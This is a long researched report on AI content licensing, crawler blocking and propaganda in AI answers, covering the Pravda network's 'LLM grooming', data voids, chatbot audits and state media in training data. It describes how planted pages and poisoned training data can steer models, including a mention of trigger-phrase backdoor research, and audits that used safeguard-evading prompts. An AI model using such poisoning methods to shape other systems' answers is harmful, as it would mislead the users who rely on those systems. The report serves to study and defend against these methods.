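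The fullest account of this market is *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, a report by Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. They interviewed or consulted more than 35 publishers, creators and licensing startups. In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Radsch sets out their argument that a few large publishers make private deals, a growing group of middlemen sells access on behalf of others, and everyone else goes unpaid. She describes a "double bind" in which publishers that have lost visitors to AI seek licensing income from the companies that took those visitors. Microsoft, for instance, runs a marketplace for publishers' content, and its own assistant, Copilot, was to be the first buyer, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

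During 2025, the click-through rate from AI answers fell from 8.8% to 1.3% for publishers with licensing deals, and from 0.8% to 0.27% for the rest, according to figures Price quotes from the report. The rate for licensed publishers fell much more, but it was still nearly five times the rate for the others. The figures therefore don't quite support Radsch's further claim that licensed publishers' advantage in clicks had essentially disappeared by the end of the year.

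### Charging crawlers by the page

Publishers too small for a private deal could instead charge crawlers for each page. Cloudflare, whose servers sit between many websites and their visitors, began testing such a system in 2025. When an AI crawler requests a page, Cloudflare can reply with a price. If the crawler's operator agrees to pay, Cloudflare collects the money for the publisher. Otherwise, the crawler doesn't get the page.

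Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched the same year, lets sites state their terms in a common format. A site's robots.txt file links to a licence that software can read, which might allow free use with credit or require a subscription, a fee for each page fetched or a fee each time an answer uses the page. RSL can't make anyone pay. According to the Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*, the rate at which AI bots bypassed voluntary restrictions rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months. To enforce its terms, a site needs someone who can recognise a crawler and refuse to serve it.

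This gives Cloudflare and its competitors considerable power. Radsch estimates in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026) that about 20% of internet traffic passes through Cloudflare. In mid-2025 the company made blocking AI crawlers the default for new customers, so one setting now determines what AI can read on many sites whose owners may never have thought about it. Cloudflare also decides which bots count as AI crawlers.

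A website can change Cloudflare's setting or move to a competitor such as Fastly. A new AI company has less choice, because it can read a site behind Cloudflare only on the terms Cloudflare enforces. Few sites will block Google's crawler, because it brings them search visitors. Paid crawling could therefore protect the strongest AI company from newer ones.

It's unclear how much money publishers would make. Price reports that OpenAI's crawlers fetched about 1,700 pages for every visitor they sent to a publisher. At half a cent a page, OpenAI would owe $8.50 per visitor, far more than a site usually earns from showing a visitor ads. But OpenAI would presumably fetch fewer pages, or fetch them from sites that charge nothing. Middlemen may also take a large cut. Radsch says that ProRata keeps half, though TollBit charges publishers nothing.

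### Does a licence bring influence as well as income?

A publisher that licenses its content to an AI company might gain influence if the company also cites it more. OtterlyAI and PressRanger, which sell services to marketers, tested whether licensed publishers get more citations, using 129.3 million citations from June 2026. Among news pages that ChatGPT cited, those from publishers with an OpenAI deal averaged 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from publishers without one.

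Licensed publishers are mostly large and well known, so AI systems would probably cite them often even without a license. The study partly allows for this by examining publishers that signed only with OpenAI. Their pages received 112% more citations than unlicensed publishers' pages on ChatGPT, but only 45% more on other systems. Dividing 2.12 by 1.45 gives an advantage of about 46% specific to ChatGPT. Google's and Perplexity's partners had no such advantage on those companies' systems.

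Yang's data suggest the same. Time, El País, the Spanish sports daily AS, The Atlantic and Le Monde were among the ten news sites that OpenAI's models cited most, but none was in the top 20 for Google or Perplexity. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists deals that OpenAI had signed with the owners of all five. OpenAI's models cited AS three times as often as the BBC, which is hard to explain by reputation alone.

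The marketing firm BuzzStream is more sceptical that partnerships with AI companies increase a publisher's citations. It found in *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* that OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, but they also owned seven of the ten most cited news sites across all the systems tested. AP supplies Google's Gemini with a live news feed, yet Gemini never cited AP in BuzzStream's data. OpenAI may also have chosen to sign publishers whose pages already suited its search. Comparing the same publishers before and after their deals would be a better test.

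If the effect is real, it probably arises in retrieval. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited only pages that its own searches had returned, and that those searches ranked pages differently from Google and Bing. How a page was written mattered much less than whether ChatGPT's search found it. A licence could help a publisher by giving OpenAI reliable access to its pages, or OpenAI could rank its partners higher, and outsiders can't tell which.

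Licensed publishers' influence may also have little to do with news. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that 58.8% of citations to these publishers went to lists of best products, buying guides, money advice and product reviews, and only 5.1% to dated news articles. On this evidence, a licence gives a publisher more influence over what people buy than over how they see an election.

### Does blocking leave AI with worse sources?

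Many reliable publishers now block AI crawlers, so AI systems could end up reading more from the sites that allow them. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. In the study's own crawl, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In archived copies from September 2023, the figures were 23% and 4.6%.

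In May 2025, 52.5% of the reputable sites and 4.8% of the misinformation sites blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. As a rough calculation, suppose that 95 of every 100 news pages come from reputable sites and five from misinformation sites, and that the crawler obeys the blocks. It can then read about 45 reputable pages and nearly five misinformation pages, so misinformation's share of what it can read rises from 5% to almost 10%.

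The real gap may be smaller, because sites can also block crawlers at the server. When the researchers sent requests labelled as coming from Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused them. The difference was larger with an older Anthropic label, which 18.0% of the reputable sites and 10.2% of the misinformation sites refused. Some of these refusals may come from security services that block most bots, whatever the site's owner thinks about AI.

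AI companies can filter training data and rank reliable sites higher in retrieval, and their citations suggest that they do. In spring 2025, when about half of reputable sites already blocked GPTBot, Yang classed 96.2% of OpenAI's news citations and about 90% of Perplexity's as high quality. Nobody outside the companies can check whether their filters work equally well on training data.

When an AI model searching the web is blocked from an article, it usually uses another outlet's version of the same story. Bridgman and Owen asked four models with web search about 140 recent Canadian articles. The models covered 64% of the paywalled articles and 70% of the free ones, mostly by finding the story elsewhere, though they sometimes cited the paywalled page itself. That version may be less accurate or credit the wrong outlet. In an early test by CJR, ChatGPT attributed an Orlando Sentinel article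 to Time.

Publishers that block AI crawlers have probably done more to shift credit to other publishers than to fill AI answers with propaganda. The risk of propaganda is greater on subjects that few reliable outlets cover, where the loss of one outlet could leave a planted page as the best match.

### What a large supplier can do

The BBC is a major source that has tried to withdraw from some AI tools. In January 2026, IPPR put 100 news questions to four of these tools. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, which the BBC blocks, never cited it and used the Guardian in 58% of answers. Perplexity cited the BBC for 36% of questions despite a block, and Google's AI Overviews cited it for 52.5% of the questions that produced an overview. OpenAI told City AM that it respects the BBC's choice (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*).

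ChatGPT still answered the questions, so the BBC's withdrawal seems to have harmed OpenAI little. The withdrawal gave the Guardian a larger part in what ChatGPT's British users read about the news. A licence can't fully explain the Guardian's prominence, because Gemini also used the paper in 53% of its answers. IPPR's test was small, but it shows why a single newspaper can't charge much for ordinary news.

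Publishers could raise the prices they charge AI companies more easily if they acted together. In October 2026, more than 40 organisations, including The New York Times, the news agency AFP and The Economist, joined a coalition called SPUR to set standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). If the largest news agencies held out for higher prices together, AI companies would have trouble replacing them. But newspapers worldwide reprint agency reports, so an agency that wants to keep its reports from AI crawlers must persuade those newspapers to block them too. For the same reason, counts of citations to AP's website understate how much of AP's reporting AI systems use.

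Reddit has more freedom to act, because one company controls access to millions of conversations that exist nowhere else. It can refuse to renew a licence or raise the price. But Muck Rack's figures suggest that ChatGPT and Claude can work with hardly any citations to Reddit. Reddit also depends on volunteer moderators, who closed thousands of forums in protest when it began charging for access to its data in 2023. Reddit's rules on deleting posts or allowing promotion affect what AI systems find, and so do the decisions of individual moderators.

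Wikipedia's influence comes from its editing rules, since it can't withdraw or charge for text it has already published. In 2017, editors of the English edition decided that the Daily Mail was generally unreliable and should not normally be used as a source. A model that learns from Wikipedia's articles inherits that judgement, whatever the AI company thinks of the newspaper. Editors debate such rules in public and none can impose one alone, which makes Wikipedia's influence harder to misuse than an owner's.

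An AI company that dislikes Wikipedia editors' decisions could use an old copy of the site, but the copy would soon be out of date. It could also build a replacement, as xAI did with Grokipedia, though AI answers still cite Wikipedia far more often.

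## Can propagandists change AI answers by publishing for crawlers?

Wikipedia and Reuters influence AI answers partly because people already read and trust them. A propagandist can try to influence answers without human readers by publishing large amounts of text for crawlers to collect, so that large language models (LLMs) will absorb or retrieve it and repeat its claims. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, calls this LLM grooming. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites with millions of articles and very few human readers.

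### A news network without an audience

The network started in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, ran the sites. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, which rates news sites, counts 150 sites aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages. Viginum counted over 190, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026).

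The sites copy and translate almost all their material from Russian officials, pro-Kremlin influencers and state media (news outlets that a government owns, directs or coordinates). The American Sunlight Project estimated that they publish about 20,000 articles every two days, or 3.6 million a year. When NewsGuard checked, one of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

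NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project conclude that the network publishes mainly for machines. They infer this from its huge output, its lack of an audience and Viginum's finding that the sites use search engine optimisation to rank higher in search results. NewsGuard says it has confirmed the aim, but it cites no statement or document from the people who run the network. It quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow and runs a different set of fake news sites. Dougan told a roundtable there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that at least one propagandist has had the idea, but it doesn't establish what TigerWeb intends.

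Other explanations are possible. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor rewarded for volume might publish millions of unread articles even if no chatbot picked them up.

Even a very low success rate could be worthwhile for the network. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users got an answer based on the network's pages each week, that would be 1,200 people, more than the English-language site reaches in a month. That would still be far too few to shift public opinion in any country.

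### Why odd questions bring up planted pages

A planted page can affect an answer through retrieval or through training. Retrieval is quicker and much better documented.

Most questions about the war in Ukraine don't bring up planted pages. Sadeghi (2025) reports in *AI and Data Voids* that when NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, all except China's DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity and rejected the Kremlin's denials. So many reliable pages cover Bucha that a planted page repeating the denials has little chance of ranking near the top.

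Propaganda is much more likely to change AI answers in a data void, a topic with few reliable pages. In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Before the story, the name had been associated online only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. A search for the name and the strike would therefore find little except the false story, and several chatbots repeated it as fact.

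A propagandist who invents an event also creates a data void, because reporters don't write about things that haven't happened. The void is filled only when someone publishes a denial, and small, specific claims are the least likely to be denied.

Alyukov and colleagues tested how much chatbots' answers depend on the question. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Three of the questions concerned well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had debunked. Of the ten narrower questions, five came from NewsGuard's audit of the network and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, including ones about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

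Thirty-four of the 320 answers to narrow questions (about 11%) cited the network, but none of the 96 answers to broad questions did. Nearly all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, so part of the weakness may come from how that product searches. Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. But about a third of the other 30 presented the network as one side of conflicting reports, and only one explicitly described the site as spreading disinformation.

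Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain these results better than grooming does. They argue that a network aiming at data voids would concentrate on obscure stories, but this one translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a good argument about the network's intent, but it is less reassuring about the effect, because a network that copies everything will fill many data voids without targeting them.

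The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, only on data voids, in this case topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers.

An answer can repeat a claim while attributing it or casting doubt on it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude's presented it as true in 28% of cases and Mistral's in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it hadn't. Claude reported the Russian Defence Ministry's claim and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question were all worded differently. Some stated as fact that Russia had taken the village,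 and at least one said there was no evidence that it had.

Few people would ask a chatbot about Volnoye or Jepp Hansen unless they had already come across the story, perhaps on social media. They are using the chatbot to check the story, so a bad answer makes a rumour seem verified. This may have happened recently in the United States. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accusing the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct appeared online. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from the video. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia.

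AI companies can block the network's sites, but the same claims are available elsewhere. When NewsGuard retested chatbots in May 2025, some had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the claims, now citing other Russian propaganda, according to Sadeghi, a NewsGuard editor. NewsGuard sells AI companies a product for filtering out such material. GDI got a similar result when it gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the test was too small to detect a modest effect.

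### How much has reached the training data?

Propaganda that gets into training data is harder to remove. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that Common Crawl's web archive held 37 of the Pravda network's English-language pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

The number of pages from the network has grown dramatically but is still tiny compared with the size of a crawl. Each crawl collects roughly 2 billion items, so 40,000 pages come to about 0.002% of one crawl. The pages built up over many crawls, so their share of the whole archive is even smaller. But on a subject that few other sites cover, the network's share of the relevant pages could be much larger.

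DFRLab writes that this material will "almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but it could not test that prediction. The lab checks what a model has memorised by giving it the first sentence of a known article and seeing whether it continues with the original text. This works best on a base model, which continues text and has not been trained as a chatbot, but companies have released few large ones. DFRLab used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles.

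The lab could still use the model to test older propaganda, and the results were uneven:

| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies | Almost the whole text |
| A fake news site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing |
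| Ordinary articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that spread state media | Pages without their text | Nothing |
| A press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, spread through Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Almost the whole text |

Glassbridge's articles failed because its sites load the text with JavaScript, code that runs in a reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved empty pages. Doppelgänger's pages were readable, but Meta filters what it takes from the archive and may have discarded them. RT's article was probably easier to memorise because the same text appeared many times, whereas Doppelgänger's thousands of pages contained many different articles. A propagandist can't see these filters and may learn only years later whether a campaign worked.

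DFRLab's test showed that RT's article had entered the training data, but not that it had changed the model's answers. Running the same test on a newer model wouldn't solve this problem, because a model that can complete the article from its first sentence may still say that the story is false when a user asks about it.

In October 2025, Anthropic published research with the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's AI Security Institute that tested whether planted documents could make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. DFRLab cites this research to argue that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers, but the effect tested is much narrower than changing a model's account of a war.

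Developers can also filter the material out of their training data, as the makers of TildeOpen did with the Pravda network's sites and others under EU sanctions. Filtering takes effort, and DFRLab expects smaller developers to do less of it.

Accurate pages can enter a model by the same route. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. Of the 2,268 answers, 81% rejected the fabrication, 3% repeated it and 16% left the truth unclear. When at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked the story, the models rejected it 93% of the time, compared with 76% when none had.

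Fact-checkers tend to choose stories that have already attracted attention, so other coverage may explain part of this difference. But the models often used wording specific to corrections published before their training ended, which suggests that they had learned from those corrections. If so, a single fact-check published in time for the next model's training can counter a campaign that took far more work to produce.

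### Why the audits disagree

Published estimates of how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda range from 5% to 70%, and the audits differ in what they ask and what they count as a failure. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports another audit, in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, tested how often four chatbots cited Russian state sources about the war. Huo reports that NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard in July 2026 to test six chatbots on false stories from Russia, China and Iran.

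| Audit | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims the Pravda network had spread, each asked in three ways | 450 from ten chatbots | 33% repeated the claim and 12% linked to the network |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, ten of them about narrow claims | 416 from four chatbots | 5% repeated a false claim and 8% cited the network |
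| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Five broad topics about the war, in five languages | 300 from four chatbots | 18% cited a Russian state source, with only two links to the network |
| Huo, July 2026 | 15 recent false stories, each asked in two ways | 180 from six chatbots | About three-quarters debunked the story |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims in data voids | 128 from each of two models | About 70% repeated the claim, often with a source or a caveat |

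The figures for links to Pravda are the easiest to reconcile, because answers linked to the network more often when the questions were about its own stories. NewsGuard asked only about claims the network had spread, and 12% of the answers linked to it. Alyukov and colleagues included some better-known falsehoods, and 8% did. ISD asked about broad subjects such as peace talks and refugees, and found only two links in 300 answers, under 1%.

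The wording of the questions also contributed to the gap between 33% and 5% for repeating false claims. NewsGuard wrote a third of its questions in the voice of a "malign actor" trying to obtain misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Few ordinary users write that way. But harmless questions also got false answers. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, which they hadn't, four of the ten chatbots said yes and cited the network.

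NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim and merely urged caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions. NewsGuard also didn't give separate results for each chatbot, so outsiders can't tell whether a few weak chatbots raised the average. In the smaller study, Gemini alone supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers.

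Refusals make chatbots' error rates harder to compare over time. In NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, 18% of the time the chatbots declined to answer or said they didn't know. By September, they answered every question NewsGuard asked, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). A chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a falsehood, so its error rate can rise simply because it answers more questions.

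The wording of a question also affected which sources chatbots cited. In ISD's test, they cited Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% when the question assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% when it demanded evidence for one. People who already lean towards the Kremlin's account are therefore more likely to get answers that cite Russian state sources.

The British think tank Demos asked five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outfit that the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. About one in six of the 3,000 answers supported the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Mistral told reporters that it takes disinformation extremely seriously. OpenAI said that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of sources, cites them openly and filters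 harmful content.

None of these audits estimates how often ordinary users see propaganda in AI answers, because none started with a sample of the questions those users ask. Only the companies have the records needed to draw such a sample. A 70% failure rate on questions that almost nobody asks may mislead fewer people than a 1% failure rate on a common question.

### Is AI worse than a list of links?

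Search engines had data voids long before chatbots existed, so a fair test compares chatbots with search engines. NPR put its 30 questions to the chatbots, which all had web access, and to four search engines. For each false story, NPR asked one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Every chatbot challenged the monastery question's premise, and so did Google's AI Overview.

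To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the false story at all. It counted a page of search results as a failure if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search results, while the AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the results themselves.

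The chatbots' advantage is more convincing because the test was lenient toward the search engines. A results page passed if it had one good link, even if most people would have clicked a bad one. AI answers and search results cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites at largely similar rates, so the chatbots seem to have done better by evaluating their sources rather than by avoiding bad ones. For instance, when asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures appeared to come from Chinese state media.

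The poor result for summaries deserves more attention because they reach many people who never open a chatbot. Google's Overviews debunked most of the false stories, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Google showed an Overview for 27 of the 30 questions, while Bing showed a summary for fewer than half, so the three companies' figures cover different sets of questions.

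Google disputed the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links and that such searches are rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said it bases its answers on search results and encourages people to check the sources. Bing no longer produces a summary for the questions on which it had failed, and Google has updated some of its answers, but these changes cover only questions a reporter had asked.

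Huo reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, as happens in data voids. In NPR's own test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Anthropic replied that it designs Claude to note when sources conflict or carry a particular viewpoint.

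### The open outlets do better than the hidden ones

The Pravda network is a small part of the state propaganda that AI systems read. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state media articles from web-crawl data, about 3,000 times the 40,000 Pravda pages DFRLab found. When AI systems cite sources from hostile states, they mostly cite outlets that operate openly.

The largest audit of such citations is *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. It collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of those citations, and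 Russian state media and institutions for most of the rest.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how AI systems search in each language. A search in Russian is likely to find large Russian outlets, many of them state-controlled, just as a search in English finds the BBC. The hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids don't explain the pattern. Their share also didn't rise before the election, as it might have if someone had been running a campaign. The pattern extends beyond Latvia, as Russian-language answers about Sweden's 2026 election cited such sources 20.9% of the time.

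ISD found that language made little difference, but it tested only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. A Latvian who asks the same question in Latvian and in Russian may get answers that draw on quite different sources.

The answers in the Latvian study were generally factual, so the 34.6% is not an error rate. But they rarely mentioned that a source was state-owned. An accurate answer can still reflect a state outlet's choice of which facts matter, and readers who don't know the source have little reason to look for other facts.

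The EU has blocked RT and its sister outlet Sputnik since shortly after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Most chatbots still give users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). ISD has asked the European Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply to chatbots. Even a strict rule would be hard to enforce site by site, because other websites can republish the articles. When ISD asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT each time cited a copy of an English-language RT article on a little-known Azerbaijani website.

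## Do governments that control their press also shape AI answers?

Governments aim most state media at their own citizens, unlike RT, which addresses foreigners, or the Pravda network, which may publish mainly for crawlers. AI models learn from this domestic text too. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) argues that a government that controls its press therefore shapes AI models it neither owns nor regulates.

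A government that controls its press tells newspapers what to print, other websites copy the articles, and censors remove much of the criticism. Crawlers collect what is left, and a model trained on it learns to describe the country's leaders the same way. This can happen without anyone involved thinking about AI. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reports no evidence that governments were trying to influence models in the past. A state that already scripts its newspapers gets this influence as a by-product, unlike a propagandist who has to pay for every page planted for crawlers. The influence can also reach models built abroad, whereas China's rules for AI companies apply only to services offered in China.

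### Scripted news in the training data

Waight and colleagues support the argument with six studies, five of them mainly about China. In the first, they searched 189 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long stretches of wording shared with what they call state-coordinated media. That material consisted of about 530,000 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government and about 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

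About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. The rate was similar for documents that mentioned football or the weather, but it ranged from 3% to 24% for those that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so an AI company that excluded those sites would still take in most of the matching text.

The researchers found 41 matches for every document from Chinese-language Wikipedia. This ratio overstates the gap because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

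AI companies don't disclose their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised the scripts. The team chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Like DFRLab's test of the RT article, this test doesn't show that the text changed the models' answers.

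Companies have since retired the models in the paper, so co-author Solomon Messing and his colleagues repeated the work on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports higher memorisation rates in newer and larger models. Part of the increase may come from the method, because the team told the new models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to four times as much, which gave them more chances to produce a match. But the team tested both kinds of phrase under the same conditions within each model, and models still completed state-coordinated phrases more often than ordinary ones.

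### Does the scripted text change the answers?

The third study is the only one that directly tests whether state-coordinated text causes answers more favourable to the government. The researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, a small open model originally trained on very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted but still state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third on other Chinese web pages. The researchers then tuned every copy on the same English instructions and asked it 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged which answers were more favourable.

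After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The original model called China an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China "is a democratic country", while the copy trained on other web pages still called it autocratic.

Those other pages also made the model more favourable to the government, but less than scripted news did. Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, though censorship affects much of that text too. Training on scripted news affected answers most in Chinese and in languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese, but it also affected answers in English.

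The experiment may exaggerate the effect on commercial models. The scripted news came near the end of the copies' training, and later material tends to influence a model more. A commercial model's training data would normally mix the same articles with a vast amount of other text.

### One question, two languages

If commercial models have learned from scripted news, they should give more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The fourth study put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages in November 2023. Nine research assistants compared the answers, which had been translated into a single language to hide which prompt each came from. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

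With AI models as judges, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. Chinese prompts also tended to produce more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea, but not about Britain or the United States.

The fifth study in *State Media Influences LLM Responses* repeated the comparison with questions from real people, including 822 Chinese-language prompts to ChatGPT that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Claude 3 Sonnet answered the Chinese version more favourably nearly 75% of the time, and GPT-4o did so about 68% of the time. Half of a separate sample of political prompts asked ChatGPT to write something for school or work, so any slant could also reach people who never used the chatbot.

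These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they don't show that state media is the reason. The percentages also measure only how often one answer is more favorable, not by how much.

The sixth study looks for the same pattern in 37 other countries. The team chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that each language could be connected with one government. This rules out English, Spanish and Arabic. The team put about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions to four models, in that country's language and in English. They then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, on which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders scores countries from 0 to 100.

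The answer in the national language was more often the more favorable one in countries with less press freedom. For Claude 3 Sonnet, it was more favorable 75% of the time in the least free group, which includes Turkmenistan and Vietnam, and 54% of the time in the freest. This is a correlation, and countries with controlled presses differ from those with free presses in many other ways. For example, they may have fewer web pages or languages that the models handle badly.

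The pattern didn't appear when the team asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, as it should have if the models were simply more polite in Turkmen. The main result held in most tests that used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison.

Good Authority reports that GPT-5.5 shows the same relationship with press freedom. In the new tests, the team left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. Leaving out refusals could hide some political influence, since a model may refuse the questions where criticism would be most likely.

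### How much state media is there in other languages?

The Chinese-language web is enormous, and in smaller languages a government's output can make up a much larger share of the available text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, an October 2026 study, measures that share by counting pages from state media websites in two open training datasets. It separates outlets whose editorial line a government controls from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

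| Language | State media's share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of state media pages | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

A government can control media in a language whose speakers it doesn't rule. The study relies on a database that reclassified the US Agency for Global Media from independent to state-controlled in 2025. That agency funds Radio Free Asia, which has long criticised Beijing in Uyghur, so some of the Uyghur pages counted as state-controlled may be American.

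State media makes up only 0.2% of Chinese pages in this dataset, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in their *Nature* study. The two figures are compatible because the dataset counts only pages on the outlets' own websites. Only 12% of the study's matches came from government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. If other websites copy state media as often in Khmer or Belarusian as in Chinese, the table greatly understates state media's share in those languages.

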